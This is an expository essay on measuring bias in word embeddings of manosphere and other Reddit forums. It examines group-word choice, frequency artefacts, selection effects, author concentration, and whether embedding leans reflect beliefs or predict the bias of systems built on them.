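At 300 lines each, the 93 women's clusters in r/TheRedPill would require somebody to read 27,900 lines. Lucy and colleagues offer a way to choose some of them. They use BERT's sentence-specific vectors to place each mention of a group on a scale between two opposites, such as *lovable* and *detestable*. The scale is itself a vector:

$$V = \bar{d} - \bar{p}$$

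Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of the vectors for *detestable* and similar adjectives, and $\bar{p}$ is the average for *lovable* and similar ones. A mention's score is its cosine similarity to $V$, so a higher score means a more detestable context.

Opposites often appear in similar sentences, which can make their vectors hard to tell apart. The researchers therefore collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective and had BERT predict the missing word. They dropped sentences where BERT gave opposites a higher probability than synonyms, and kept the 100 where synonyms were most likely.

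They then studied over two billion words and word pieces from 60 subreddits and seven other forums, nearly all of them in the manosphere. For comparison, they used five mainstream relationship forums, including r/dating_advice. Before scoring a sentence, they replaced the word for women with *person* or *people*, so that they could score the rest of the sentence without the effect of an insulting word.

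The contexts around women were more detestable, sickening and dirty in the manosphere than in the mainstream forums, and the negative associations peaked between late 2017 and mid-2019. This is stronger evidence of hostility than a word's bias in an ordinary embedding, because people can read the sentence behind each score. For example, "these people pollute our public" scores 0.240, near the detestable end, while a writer's description of "two little people" as "absolutely amazing" scores -0.156, near the other end.

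The highest- and lowest-scoring sentences are extremes, not typical examples, so they can't replace a random sample. The lovable end also includes "people who are this young and attractive", which praises women only for their youth and looks. The line about pollution would probably get a similar score if the commenter had quoted it to condemn it. Lucy and colleagues call embeddings a "foggy window" and suggest reading the sentences at the extremes to resolve some of the uncertainty.

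Jargon is a problem for these models too, because BERT learned mostly from ordinary English. *LISTN* (de Kock, 2024) presents a tool that finds a community's own vocabulary by learning vectors for users as well as words, month by month. De Kock trained it on four million comments and posts, mostly from the manosphere, and tested how well it picked out in-group words from a list of 1,803. The results were scored by average precision, which measures how highly the correct words rank and has a maximum of 1. A random ranking would score 0.52, searching an ordinary word2vec embedding for the neighbours of known jargon scored 0.56, and the new tool scored 0.77.

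The other words in a cluster are a poor guide to whether a word is jargon. The new tool did best when it sorted the users into five groups, and its score fell to 0.63 when it treated them all as one community. A word may be used by only one faction, so it helps to check whether the lines in a sample come from the same few people.

Even this test focused mainly on newly coined words, such as *foid*, an insult for women, because researchers find it hard to spot ordinary words that have acquired a special meaning, like *plate*. When de Kock and a specialist on the manosphere judged the candidates for the test, they had three examples of each word in use and the name of the forum.

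## Which findings come from the method itself

Someone who reads a few hundred comments containing *abusive* can find out why the word leans towards men. But some leans come from the choice of group words or from the way embeddings work, and the comments don't explain them. A reader who expects an explanation may still find a plausible one, so researchers should check that a lean is in the text before they interpret it.

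### Group words

A discovery tool doesn't need a list of suspected biases, but someone still has to choose the words that represent each group, and a different choice can change the result. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues also borrowed the lists they used on Reddit, taking the gender lists from a 2002 psychology study and the religion lists from a 2018 study of American texts, neither of which was designed for Reddit.

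Antoniak and Mimno imagined a researcher who wants to know whether book reviewers write more negatively about women in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of words for "women" were to a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. Depending on the list, the researcher would have found a large difference between the genres or none. When van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the analysis with their own code, the lists again disagreed.

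Part of this disagreement is unsurprising, because one of the six lists contains *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*, which describe stereotypes of women rather than women in general. Antoniak and Mimno found similar mistakes in other lists. A list for domestic work included *mom*, so it would connect housework with women in almost any text. A list for ugliness included *fat* and *wrinkled*, which builds a prejudice into the measurement.

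In r/atheism, the group words probably add to the contrast between politics and doctrine, because the two lists aren't matched. Five of the 18 words for Islam are titles, such as *sultan* and *imam*, and two are things people wear (*turban* and *veil*). The 15 words for Christianity include *salvation* but no *pope*, *bishop* or *king*.

The tool averages the vectors on each list regardless of how often people use the words, so *emir* can count for as much as *muslim*. Commenters probably mention ayatollahs mostly when they discuss Iran, which would pull the Islam average towards news and politics. *Salvation* would pull the Christianity average towards doctrine. A cluster about governments could then lean towards Islam even if commenters wrote just as much about the political power of churches.

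The names and places that lean towards Islam are probably the findings most at risk of coming from the method itself. The cluster of *terrorism*, *jihad* and *extremism* is at less risk, since those words would probably lean towards Islam even if the list contained only *muslim* and *islam*.

Researchers could check whether a finding comes from the choice of words by running the tool again with matched lists. One pair might be *muslim, islam, mosque, koran* and *christian, christianity, church, bible*. Another could add titles to both sides, such as *imam* and *ayatollah* for Islam and *priest* and *pope* for Christianity. A finding that appears with every reasonable pair of lists is much less likely to come from the choice of words. Antoniak and Mimno recommend this kind of comparison and want researchers to publish their lists with the reasons for them.

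They also found that the order of the words in each list can change the results of a method that compares two lists pair by pair, including with these Islam and Christianity lists. The Reddit tool isn't affected because it averages each list.

A careful reader can notice that *sultan* is an odd choice without reading any of the comments, but finding out how much difference it makes requires running the search a second time.

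### Word frequency

Embeddings can also make common words lean towards men when the text gives no reason for it. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia for *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* and measured gender leans with the same 16 group words the Reddit team used for r/TheRedPill. The most common words leaned towards men on average with skip-gram, the method behind the Reddit models.

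This result could have come from Wikipedia itself, whose articles might use common words more often when they discuss men. The researchers therefore made five copies of the corpus and shuffled the words in each. In a shuffled copy, *war* occurs as often as before, but the words around it are there by chance, so any connection the writers made between *war* and men is gone.

The common words still leaned towards men. The lean grew with frequency and was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. It must come from the method, because nothing anyone wrote about men or women could have caused it.

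Valentini and colleagues suggest that common words end up closer to the words used to represent men, such as *he*, because embeddings record how common a word is as well as what it means. Common words tend to get similar vectors, and in Wikipedia *he* occurs 11.8 million times while *she* occurs only 3.5 million times.

A follow-up supports this explanation. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* still occurred more than three million times. With skip-gram, the most common words shifted towards women as *he* became rarer, and other words changed little. With GloVe, another way of training embeddings, the shifts were large enough for *war* and *battle* to score as more female than *hostess*. They also found the link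 between frequency and similarity in shuffled text, under all 78 combinations of training method and settings they tried.

This is a problem for salience, which multiplies bias strength by a factor that is highest for the most common words. Suppose two words in r/TheRedPill have no real lean, but the method gives a false bias strength of 0.05 to the 500th most common word and 0.01 to the 40,000th. The first false lean is five times as strong as the second before the multiplication and 15 times as strong after it. The formula helps keep rare words with unreliable vectors from ranking highly, but it also favours the words whose bias scores frequency can distort most.

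Nobody has measured how large these false leans are in r/TheRedPill, or whether they run towards men or women. The direction depends on which gender's group words are more common. On a forum where men write about women, *she* may well be as common as *he*. According to the tool's website, the words leaning towards men on the forum are more frequent than those leaning towards women. This pattern could come from distortion, if the men's group words are more common, or from the way members write.

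Training time may also be a concern, because the effect of frequency in the shuffled Wikipedia grew stronger with more training. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues trained their Reddit models for 100 passes through the comments.

The most direct check would be to shuffle the forum's comments, train the same kind of model on the shuffled text, and run the whole tool on that model. Any word that appears in both the real and the shuffled results is suspect. Neither Reddit paper includes this check, although it would need no new data and little new code.

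Researchers can also choose group words with similar average frequencies, or duplicate some of the text until the frequencies match. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that matching the frequency of every word is hard when each list has several words.

Another option is to count words directly. Valentini and colleagues tested a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how common a word $x$ is near each set of group words, $A$ and $B$:

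$$\log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

If *casual* made up 30 of every 100,000 words near the women's group words and 10 of every 100,000 near the men's, the ratio would be 3 and its natural logarithm about 1.1. In Wikipedia, this measure was slightly skewed towards men at every frequency, but the skew didn't clearly increase as words became more common.

With counts of the words that appear near the group words, a researcher can easily look up and read the lines that the program counted. However, this method misses words that appear in similar contexts to the group words but rarely near them, and its results are noisy for rare words. It would therefore work better as a check on the embedding than as a replacement for it.

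### When rare names look like hostility

Frequency can also affect how negative a group's associations look. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used American tweets from 2010 to 2014 to adapt an embedding to each of 214 metropolitan areas. They then ran the WEAT with Black and white names and pleasant and unpleasant words.

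Areas where the WEAT showed more bias against Black names also had more implicit bias on average, as measured by the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. Adjusting for differences in poverty, education and population hardly changed this. But areas with a higher WEAT score also had less racial resentment in surveys, with a correlation of -0.19, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a measure of prejudice.

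When the researchers accounted for how common the Black names were compared with the white ones, the two associations fell to 0.06 and -0.05 and were no longer significant. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so an embedding that groups words by frequency tends to put rare names nearer to negative words. Black names are rarer on Twitter in places where few Black people live, so the WEAT had mostly measured how rare the names were.

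Something similar could happen in r/atheism. *Emir*, *salaam* and *ayatollah* are probably much rarer there than *church*, *jesus* and *christian*, and that difference alone could move the Islam average closer to negative words. This is unlikely to explain why *jihad* leans towards Islam, but it could partly explain why Ferrer-Aran and colleagues found more negative sentiment across the Islam clusters.

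Reading the comments would be a poor way to detect this effect of rare group words. Someone who looked up *violent* would find real comments about Islam and violence, and might reasonably conclude that they explain the word's bias score. Those comments would not show that the score might have been lower if people had written *ayatollah* more often. To find that out, the researchers would have to count how often each group word appears and run the tool again without the rare ones.

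### Testing words that the tool chose for their lean

If you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about 11 of them will land on heads at least nine times. If you then test those 11 for fairness using the same tosses, each one will look biased, with a p-value of about 0.01 or less, because you chose it for landing on heads. If you toss them again, most will look fair.

The revised Reddit tool has a similar flaw. Its WEAT filter tests the clusters with the same vectors and group words that the tool used to pick the words, so significant results are to be expected:

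| Corpus | Lowest p-value | Highest p-value | Comparisons that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill | 0.0012 | 0.015 | All |
| r/atheism | 0.00000025 | 0.0003 | All |
| Google News | 0.00015 | 0.008 | All |

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction accounts for the number of tests, but not for how the tool chose the words. The filter removed no clusters in any of the three corpora, so the results would have been the same without it.

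The leans may still be real. If salience scores followed a bell curve, only about two of the 59,712 words in the r/TheRedPill vocabulary would be four standard deviations above the mean. The tool found 216 for women alone. The scores might not follow a bell curve even in meaningless text. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the leans are more than random scatter, though the p-values add almost nothing to that evidence.

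The appearance associations in Google News had more significant WEAT results than the associations in earlier tests, but selection also weakens the argument that they are therefore stronger. The tool found its words by searching three million words and phrases for strong leans, while the earlier tests took theirs from ready-made lists. Words chosen for their lean will usually produce more significant results.

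A fairer test would compare the career list with a list of appearance words from a thesaurus, including *handsome* and *bearded*. Appearance might still show more bias, since the tool found so many clusters about it.

Swinger and colleagues handled selection much better. Their program also picks the words that best fit each group of names before testing them, but its rotation test picks the words again each time it rotates the word vectors to break their link with the names.

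The real words therefore have to match better than the best matches the same search can find by chance. In the coin example, this means repeating the 1,000 fair coin tosses many times and counting how often the luckiest coins do as well as the ones you kept. Fewer than a third of the possible sets of words in Google News passed this test, even though the program had chosen the best words available for each set. A set that passes is much better supported than a cluster that passes the Reddit tool's filter.

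But the rotation test would probably miss the distortion caused by frequency. If common names are close to common words, a random rotation removes that closeness too, so the test would count it as a real association. Shuffling the text preserves word frequencies and can expose the problem, so a thorough study would use both checks.

The Reddit tool could use a similar test, rotating the rest of the vocabulary while the group words stay in place. A simpler method would be to split the comments in half, choose the clusters with an embedding trained on one half, and test them with an embedding trained on the other.

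Reading the comments that contain a word is only a partial safeguard against mistaking a coincidental gender lean for a meaningful one. If hardly any of the comments concern either gender, a reader may suspect a coincidence. But most common words appear in some comments about women and some about men, so a reader who already knows which way a word leans can easily find examples that fit.

### Unstable results

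Training an embedding involves chance, so two models trained on the same comments will differ slightly.

Random variation between training runs seems to be a fairly small problem for common words. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 models on each of three corpora with each of two methods, changing only the random numbers. Two of the corpora were Reddit forums of 137 million and 158 million words, close to r/TheRedPill's roughly 150 million. Most words had consistent gender scores across the models. In the Wikipedia corpus, words with very unreliable scores were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 frequent words, but they still made up only 0.1% of the full vocabulary. This is a good reason to rank words by salience, despite the risk of distortion.

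The choice of formula mattered more. Du and colleagues compared the usual difference between two cosines with two alternatives, one of which counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender. The scores correlated between 0.84 and 0.92, but agreement for most words was low on the paper's main measure of consistency. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues found that their formula and "direct bias" gave very similar lists, but both rely on cosines with the group words, so a neighbour count would be a harder test of whether the lists depend on the formula.

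The Reddit team tested how much the comments and settings affected the categories. The categories from random halves of r/TheRedPill had an average overlap of 0.83 with the original ones. If each list had about 14 categories, the average in the team's other checks, then two or three categories differed.

They also changed the settings for r/TheRedPill one at a time:

| Setting | Original value | Other values | Effect on the categories |
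|---|---|---|---|
| Words on either side (window) | 4 | 3 and 5 | Little |
| Numbers in each vector | 200 | 100 and 300 | Noticeable at 100 |
| Passes through the comments | 100 | 200 | Little |
| Repetitions of the clustering | 200 | 100 and 300 | Little |
| Cut-off for salience, in standard deviations | 4 | 2 and 3 | Larger at lower cut-offs |

The categories for women and men remained clearly different throughout. For the 2020 version, Ferrer and colleagues also left out every word that occurred fewer than 100 times. This removed more than half of the adjectives, yet 19 of the 20 top categories still leaned the same way. When they raised the minimum to 1,000 occurrences, only 13 of the 20 categories remained, and 11 of those still leaned the same way.

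These solid checks make it unlikely that the main categories are accidents of a single training run. But each random half was part of the original corpus, so some agreement was inevitable. The checks also can't detect an error that every run repeats. All the new models used the same group words, and a random half of the comments has nearly the same relative word frequencies as the whole, so if either of these distorted the original results, it would have distorted the new ones in much the same way.

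### Words with the wrong tag

Before looking for biased words, the tool uses software to label each word's part of speech. Ferrer and colleagues compared the software's labels with their own for 100 random comments from r/TheRedPill. The labels matched for 81.3% of 744 nouns but only 71.1% of 315 adjectives. Another program's labels matched less often, for 68.8% of nouns and 63.7% of adjectives.

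The 2020 version analysed only adjectives in its Reddit data, so errors in tagging parts of speech affected which words got into the results. The seven "adjectives" that leaned most towards women in r/TheRedPill include two dating services, *bumble* and *okcupid*, and the noun *unicorn*. Those that leaned most towards men include *leary* and *gurian*, which look like surnames.

A reader can catch most of these mistakes at a glance and settle the rest by reading a few comments. Missing words are much harder to notice. If the software mistakes an adjective for a noun, the 2020 version leaves the word out, however strongly it is associated with one group, and nobody who reads only the results will know. To find such words, researchers can run the tool without the filter and see what else appears.

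The revised version accepts nouns, adjectives and verbs, so mistagging one of these as another no longer removes a word. *Bumble* would be eligible with either tag. This makes sense because researchers can learn as much about how a forum discusses women from the name of a dating app as from an adjective.

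## What a finding can prove about stereotyping

Near the end of their paper, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues write that their findings "do not offer conclusive evidence of stereotyping". Earlier, they say more confidently that their results on r/TheRedPill confirm previous research on the forum's misogyny. The more careful statement is right, because a word's association with a group is not enough to show that people hold a belief about its members.

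An example from the 2020 version of the study shows how far. Ferrer and colleagues also ran their tool on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, using 13.1 million comments from 2015 and 2016. For group words they took lists of Hispanic and white surnames. The adjectives that leaned most towards the Hispanic surnames included *illegal*, *undocumented* and *undeported*. Most readers will conclude that the forum stereotyped Hispanic people as illegal immigrants. That may well be true, but it depends on five claims:

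1. *Illegal* and Hispanic surnames have similar surroundings in the comments.
2. They do because commenters describe Hispanic people as illegal immigrants.
3. The commenters mean this as a generalisation about Hispanic people.
4. The view is typical of the forum and doesn't come from a few people who post a lot.
5. It causes harm, or makes harm seem acceptable.

The tool measures only how similar the words' contexts are. Each of the other claims on the list can be false even if all the claims above it are true.

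### From shared surroundings to a generalisation

There is good evidence that Hispanic surnames and *illegal* appear in similar contexts, because *illegal* is part of a pattern. "Crime, law and order" was the fourth most common category for the Hispanic surnames, with words such as *criminal*, *unauthorized* and *unlawful*, and the tool gave that label to none of the clusters for white surnames. A whole category is less likely to be an accident than a single word. The method could still have produced some of the association, for example if Hispanic surnames are much rarer in the comments. Running the tool on shuffled comments would help settle this.

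It is harder to tell whether commenters were describing Hispanic people. The best evidence that they were is the word *undeported*, which can hardly describe anything except a person. But many of the comments may have been about immigration policy in general or a suspect in the news. Senator Ted Cruz could also help explain the result, since a list of Hispanic surnames may well include *cruz*. He was competing with Trump for the Republican nomination in these months, and some of Trump's supporters argued that he couldn't legally become president because he was born in Canada. To find out how much his name affected the result, researchers could rerun the tool without politicians' surnames and read a concordance of *illegal*, noting whom the word describes each time.

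Suppose researchers find that commenters often call people with Hispanic surnames illegal immigrants. The label may be accurate for some of those people, who may have crossed the border illegally. "Lopez was here illegally" is a claim about Lopez, whereas "they're all illegals" is a stereotype. A reader could count sentences of the second kind in a random sample, and finding many would be strong evidence that commenters were generalising.

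Even a low count wouldn't completely rule out stereotyping on the forum. Members could report every crime by a Hispanic immigrant, ignore similar crimes by other people, and never write a general sentence. Someone who read only that forum might well still learn the stereotype. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the crimes discussed on the forum with crime reports as a whole, which a concordance doesn't contain.

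The tool is better suited to a more modest conclusion, that a text contains linguistic bias. Ferrer and colleagues cite Camiel Beukeboom's definition of such bias as "a systematic asymmetry in word choice" that depends on the social category of the person described. Once a reader has checked whom the words describe, a finding can establish this kind of bias even if no one knows what the writers believe.

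### Whether a view is typical of the community

Accounts in the r/TheRedPill data wrote about 27 comments each on average, and accounts in the r/The_Donald data wrote about 55. A small number of people probably wrote far more. The training program doesn't take authorship into account, so one person with 5,000 comments can influence the vectors as much as 5,000 people with one comment each.

One person can most easily distort the results for rare words. *Gurian*, one of the seven adjectives that leaned most towards men in the 2020 results for r/TheRedPill, occurs only 16 times, and one person could have written all of them. Ranking words by salience removes most cases like this. But a word that fifty people each used 100 times would be almost as common as *casual*, and its bias would still reflect how only fifty of the forum's 106,161 authors used it.

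Ferrer and colleagues trained ten more models, each on a random half of the comments, and concluded that the biases were "extended and shared by the community". This test doesn't show that the community shared the biases. If one person wrote 1,000 comments with a particular word, each random half will contain about 500 of them, so that word's bias will look stable in all ten models.

This would be a real test if the researchers divided the authors at random instead of the comments, so that everything a person wrote went into the same half. A lean that comes from one person would then appear in only one half. The researchers could also limit how many comments each author contributes, or simply count the authors who use a word in the relevant sense.

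These checks cover only people who post. Ferrer and colleagues put the membership of r/TheRedPill at around 300,000, nearly three times the number of people who commented over six years. Many members presumably read without commenting, and some who comment may disagree with what they read. Researchers can learn what the silent members think only by asking them.

### Do embeddings reflect what people believe?

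Checking all this for every cluster would take a lot of work. If embeddings usually matched people's beliefs, researchers could place some trust in a finding before anyone read the comments. Several studies have tested how closely the two match.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They measured how far the names of occupations lean towards women or men in the Google News embedding, and compared this with the share of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. The share of women accounted for 46% of the variation in lean ($r^2 = 0.46$). Occupations with about as many women as men had no measurable lean.

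So far this suggests that the embedding reflects who does which job. But Garg and colleagues also compared the leans with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. The ratings matched the leans better than employment did, with an $r^2$ of 0.66 against 0.41 in the same analysis. When they put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significantly associated with the leans. If a job's stereotype differs from its actual workforce, the embedding apparently tends to match the stereotype.

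This is good evidence that leans can reflect stereotypes, with two reservations. The raters judged whether a job is stereotypically male or female, and people can know a stereotype without believing it. Also, the employment figures are for 2015 but the Google News articles span several years, and this mismatch would make employment look less important than it was.

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked about beliefs more directly. They had 247 online workers rate 57 kinds of people, such as nurses, senators and thugs, on 17 scales, including how good or bad such people are, how powerful they are, and what percentage of them are Black. On average, the workers estimated that 42% of thugs are Black. Joseph and Morgan then compared the average answers with 12 publicly available embeddings, and did the same for three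 older surveys.

Across all the surveys and settings, the average correlation was 0.32, so the embeddings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. The correlation depended far more on which belief was measured than on which formula was used. Embeddings captured beliefs about gender fairly well and beliefs about race poorly. Much of this difference seems to arise because respondents rated, say, mothers and bosses very differently on the gender scale, but gave most kinds of people much more similar ratings on the racial scales. Embeddings matched surveys best on the scales where the average answers were most spread out.

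Results were better for individual beliefs. Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings ranked two kinds of people in the same order as the survey about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the most extreme beliefs, the ranking was almost perfect. However, they used the survey answers to pick the best-performing embedding and formula for each scale, which someone studying a forum without a survey can't do.

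Joseph and Morgan showed that embeddings are accurate about people's most extreme beliefs, and they suggest that it may be safest to study only the most extreme results. Discovery tools already keep only words with an exceptional lean, but the finding doesn't establish that the most extreme leans in an embedding reflect beliefs. In r/TheRedPill, for example, the dating app *bumble* tops the list of adjectives for women, which doesn't indicate what members think women are like.

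A correlation with surveys can also be misleading, as van Loon and colleagues found when the rarity of Black names turned out to explain their WEAT results for American metropolitan areas. They used five measures of racial attitudes and conditions, and the table shows how strongly each one was associated with the WEAT score for bias against Black names:

| Measure | On its own | Allowing for the share of Black residents | Allowing for how common Black names are |
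|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | -0.19 | -0.09 | -0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23 | -0.12 | -0.08 |
| Residential segregation | -0.19 | -0.12 | -0.12 |

A researcher who had collected only the two bias measures, without the three that point the opposite way, would have reported that the WEAT detects prejudice. Controlling for the share of Black residents wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because both bias measures were still significantly associated with the score.

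In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019; posted to a preprint site in 2026), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues compared word embeddings with official statistics on women's position in society. They trained a separate embedding on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 American regions, then measured how strongly themed lists of words were associated with women rather than men in each one.

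In countries where words about government were more strongly associated with women, women also had more political power relative to men, with an $r^2$ of 0.28. In American regions where words about threats, such as *dangerous* and *toxic*, were more strongly associated with women, women earned less relative to men, with an $r^2$ of 0.51. No list of random words had an $r^2$ above 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest results.

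The result about government might have nothing to do with beliefs. If a country has more women in its cabinet, people will write *she* near *minister* more often, whatever they think of women in politics. The threat result is harder to explain this way. Friedman and colleagues note that it is consistent with a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened. But they didn't test this, and they say their correlations "do not describe causality". In countries where most residents speak another language, English tweets may also come from an unusual group of people.

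There is fair evidence that strong leans in large collections of general text often match widespread stereotypes about gender. The evidence for race and religion is much weaker. It is also unclear how far this applies to r/TheRedPill or r/atheism, because none of these researchers surveyed a forum's members and compared their answers with an embedding of the members' comments.

### Harm on the forum and beyond it

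Some harms can be shown without a long chain of evidence. If a woman reads a comment in which men call their sexual partners "plates", it demeans her whether or not its author ever mistreats anybody. A reader can establish this harm from the text and a rough idea of how many people see such comments.

It is much harder to show that a forum leads its members to treat women worse. Men who already despise women may be more likely to join, in which case the comments would reflect their attitudes without having caused them. To tell whether the forum changed its members or attracted men who already held these attitudes, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they joined, or see how they behave after a forum closes. Neither Reddit study looked at what members do outside the forum.

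Text can also do harm through software that developers train on it. A lot of research on bias in embeddings has assumed that a biased embedding will make a system that uses it biased too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased program gets this right more often with *he* than with *she*. The other was to detect hate speech, in English and Spanish.

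Researchers made embeddings more or less biased, trained programs on each version, and checked whether the programs' errors changed along with the WEAT score. Across hundreds of models, the two had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or even a negative one in most. A developer who reduced the WEAT score could therefore leave the system's behaviour unchanged or make it worse.

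In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out that the comparison wasn't an entirely fair test of the WEAT. One of the WEAT's word lists concerns men and mathematics, while the pronoun sentences concern jobs such as physician and secretary. There is no strong reason to expect a bias about school subjects to predict errors about jobs. When Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from each task's test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of the systems' bias, but still little or none with others.

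*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the reverse case. An earlier team had reported that their measure of bias inside a language model correlated strongly with the behaviour of systems built on it, but they had used the same dataset to measure both. When *Choose Your Lenses* measured the internal bias on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025).

An association is therefore more likely to predict what a system does if it involves the same words and task as the system. Discovery tools aren't designed around a particular task. The association between clothes and women in Google News might affect a program that recommends products but not one that detects hate speech.

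Newer models haven't made this easier. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues reviewed bias measures for models such as BERT and found many of them incompatible with each other. The results depend heavily on the test sentences, the word lists and how the vectors are extracted from the model. They advise against measures based on embeddings and recommend testing the finished system instead.

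Studies from 2026 mostly support that advice. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch version of BERT and gave it sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The vector for the job often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun. Such an association could plausibly cause errors, since a translation program built on the model might turn the plumber into a man, but the study didn't test a translation program.

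In recruitment software, the vectors can directly affect which candidates an employer sees. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, audited several embedding models of this type by measuring how similar they make men's and women's biographies within the same profession. A first analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as separate evidence. The difference between two models was 0.0046, which is far too small to matter, but the p-value was practically zero. The pairs came from only a few thousand biographies, so the test had counted the same people many times.

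Under a valid test, one fine-tuning method still made men's and women's biographies much less similar. But when Yadav corrected for the overall shape of the vector space, this difference became unstable and in some cases reversed. Even a stable result wouldn't have shown whether women lose out, because the audit didn't rank any candidates for a job.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared an original ranking of applicants with nine variants that tested for demographic bias. In all nine, enough of the original top ten stayed there to pass a threshold of 0.80, borrowed from an American rule of thumb for fair hiring. Differences did appear in measures of the stability and quality of the whole ranking, but an auditor who used only the more obvious measures would have found nothing wrong. One low quality score had nothing to do with bias, because the original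 ranking also scored poorly on that measure. Testing a system directly is better than inferring its behaviour from an embedding, but someone still has to choose the measures and interpret the results.

Researchers can still use embeddings to describe how people write. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that the WEAT began as an indicator of bias, and that researchers later turned it into a predictor by "a somewhat muddy logical journey". The Reddit researchers mostly use their tool as an indicator, to learn about a community, and a forum can be misogynist whether or not anyone trains a program on its posts.

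### Agreement with other research

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues reasonably argue that their results on r/TheRedPill can be trusted because other researchers reached similar conclusions. This agreement is evidence because a flaw in the group words or the clustering might produce a false picture of a forum, but is unlikely to produce the same one that somebody else got by another method.

The strength of this argument depends on how independent the other studies are. The researchers cite three. Mountford's *Topic Modeling The Red Pill* (2018) uses another automatic method of grouping words, and a 2020 study by Farrell and colleagues uses word embeddings. The third is an article by Debbie Ging on masculinity across the manosphere. None is an ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among a group's members and talks to them.

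The researchers also relied on these studies to interpret their clusters. They read *cuck* as a sign of men competing for power because of what Ging and Farrell had written, and they connected *commitment* with theories about women's loyalty because of Mountford. They then report that their findings agree with all three, but some of that agreement comes from having used the studies to interpret the clusters. A tougher test would be to write down, before running the tool, which clusters the earlier studies lead us to expect, and then count how many appear.

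Krendel's close reading of Red Pill comments is more independent because she started from the sentences. She found that writers often present men as victims, which gives less support to the picture of men as powerful.

The case that the forum objectifies women is much stronger than the case about men, and it doesn't rest on the embedding alone. Calling a sexual partner a *plate* is demeaning however strongly the embedding associates the word with women. The tool helped by finding the word among 59,712 others.

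### What a screening tool has to prove

This suggests that a discovery tool shouldn't have to prove stereotyping if someone will read the comments before acting on the result. The r/TheRedPill corpus has roughly 150 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 10,000 hours to read it, or five years of full-time work. If the tool can direct a reader to a few thousand comments worth reading, it is useful even if many of the clusters turn out to be harmless.

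A screening tool should have a record of how often it is right. Researchers could build one by running the tool on forums that experienced moderators have already judged, without knowing the verdicts, and counting the bad forums it misses and the harmless ones it flags. Neither Reddit study did this. Finding known associations in Google News is a different test, because it involves no decision about whether to close a forum.

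### How much bias is too much

Both Reddit papers suggest that the tool could help platforms decide which communities break their content policies. Ferrer and colleagues also propose that moderators and legislators could use it to trace "the severity of bias in different communities". The 2020 paper adds that we can't determine "how much bias is too much" from the tool alone.

Bias strength is a poor measure of severity. The top adjective for women scores 0.185 in r/dating_advice (*floral*) and 0.245 in r/TheRedPill (*bumble*). One word describes flowers or dresses and the other names a dating app, so the gap is weak evidence that stereotyping is worse in r/TheRedPill, even though it fits the forums' reputations. Comparing scores from separate models is also risky. In Yadav's audit, typical similarities were between about 0.35 and 0.45 in one family of models and between 0.58 and 0.78 in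 another, for reasons unrelated to bias.

A better measure would help, but it still wouldn't tell a platform where to draw the line. Suppose that, after reading a sample of comments, a moderator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a forum is abusive enough to break the rules. Let $F$ be the cost of acting against a forum that turns out to be acceptable, and $M$ the cost of leaving an abusive one alone. Acting has the lower expected cost if $(1-p)F < pM$, which gives

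$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If the action is just to read another 300 comments, a mistake wastes about a day of someone's time. A moderator who thinks missing an abusive forum is 19 times as bad as that should do the reading whenever $p$ is above 1/20, or 5%. A moderator who thinks wrongly closing a forum is four times as bad as wrongly leaving it open should be at least 80% sure before closing it, while one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would close it at 50%.

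Two moderators could therefore agree about every comment and still disagree about what to do at 65%, because they weigh free discussion against protecting people from abuse differently. More text can't settle that disagreement, since it is about values.

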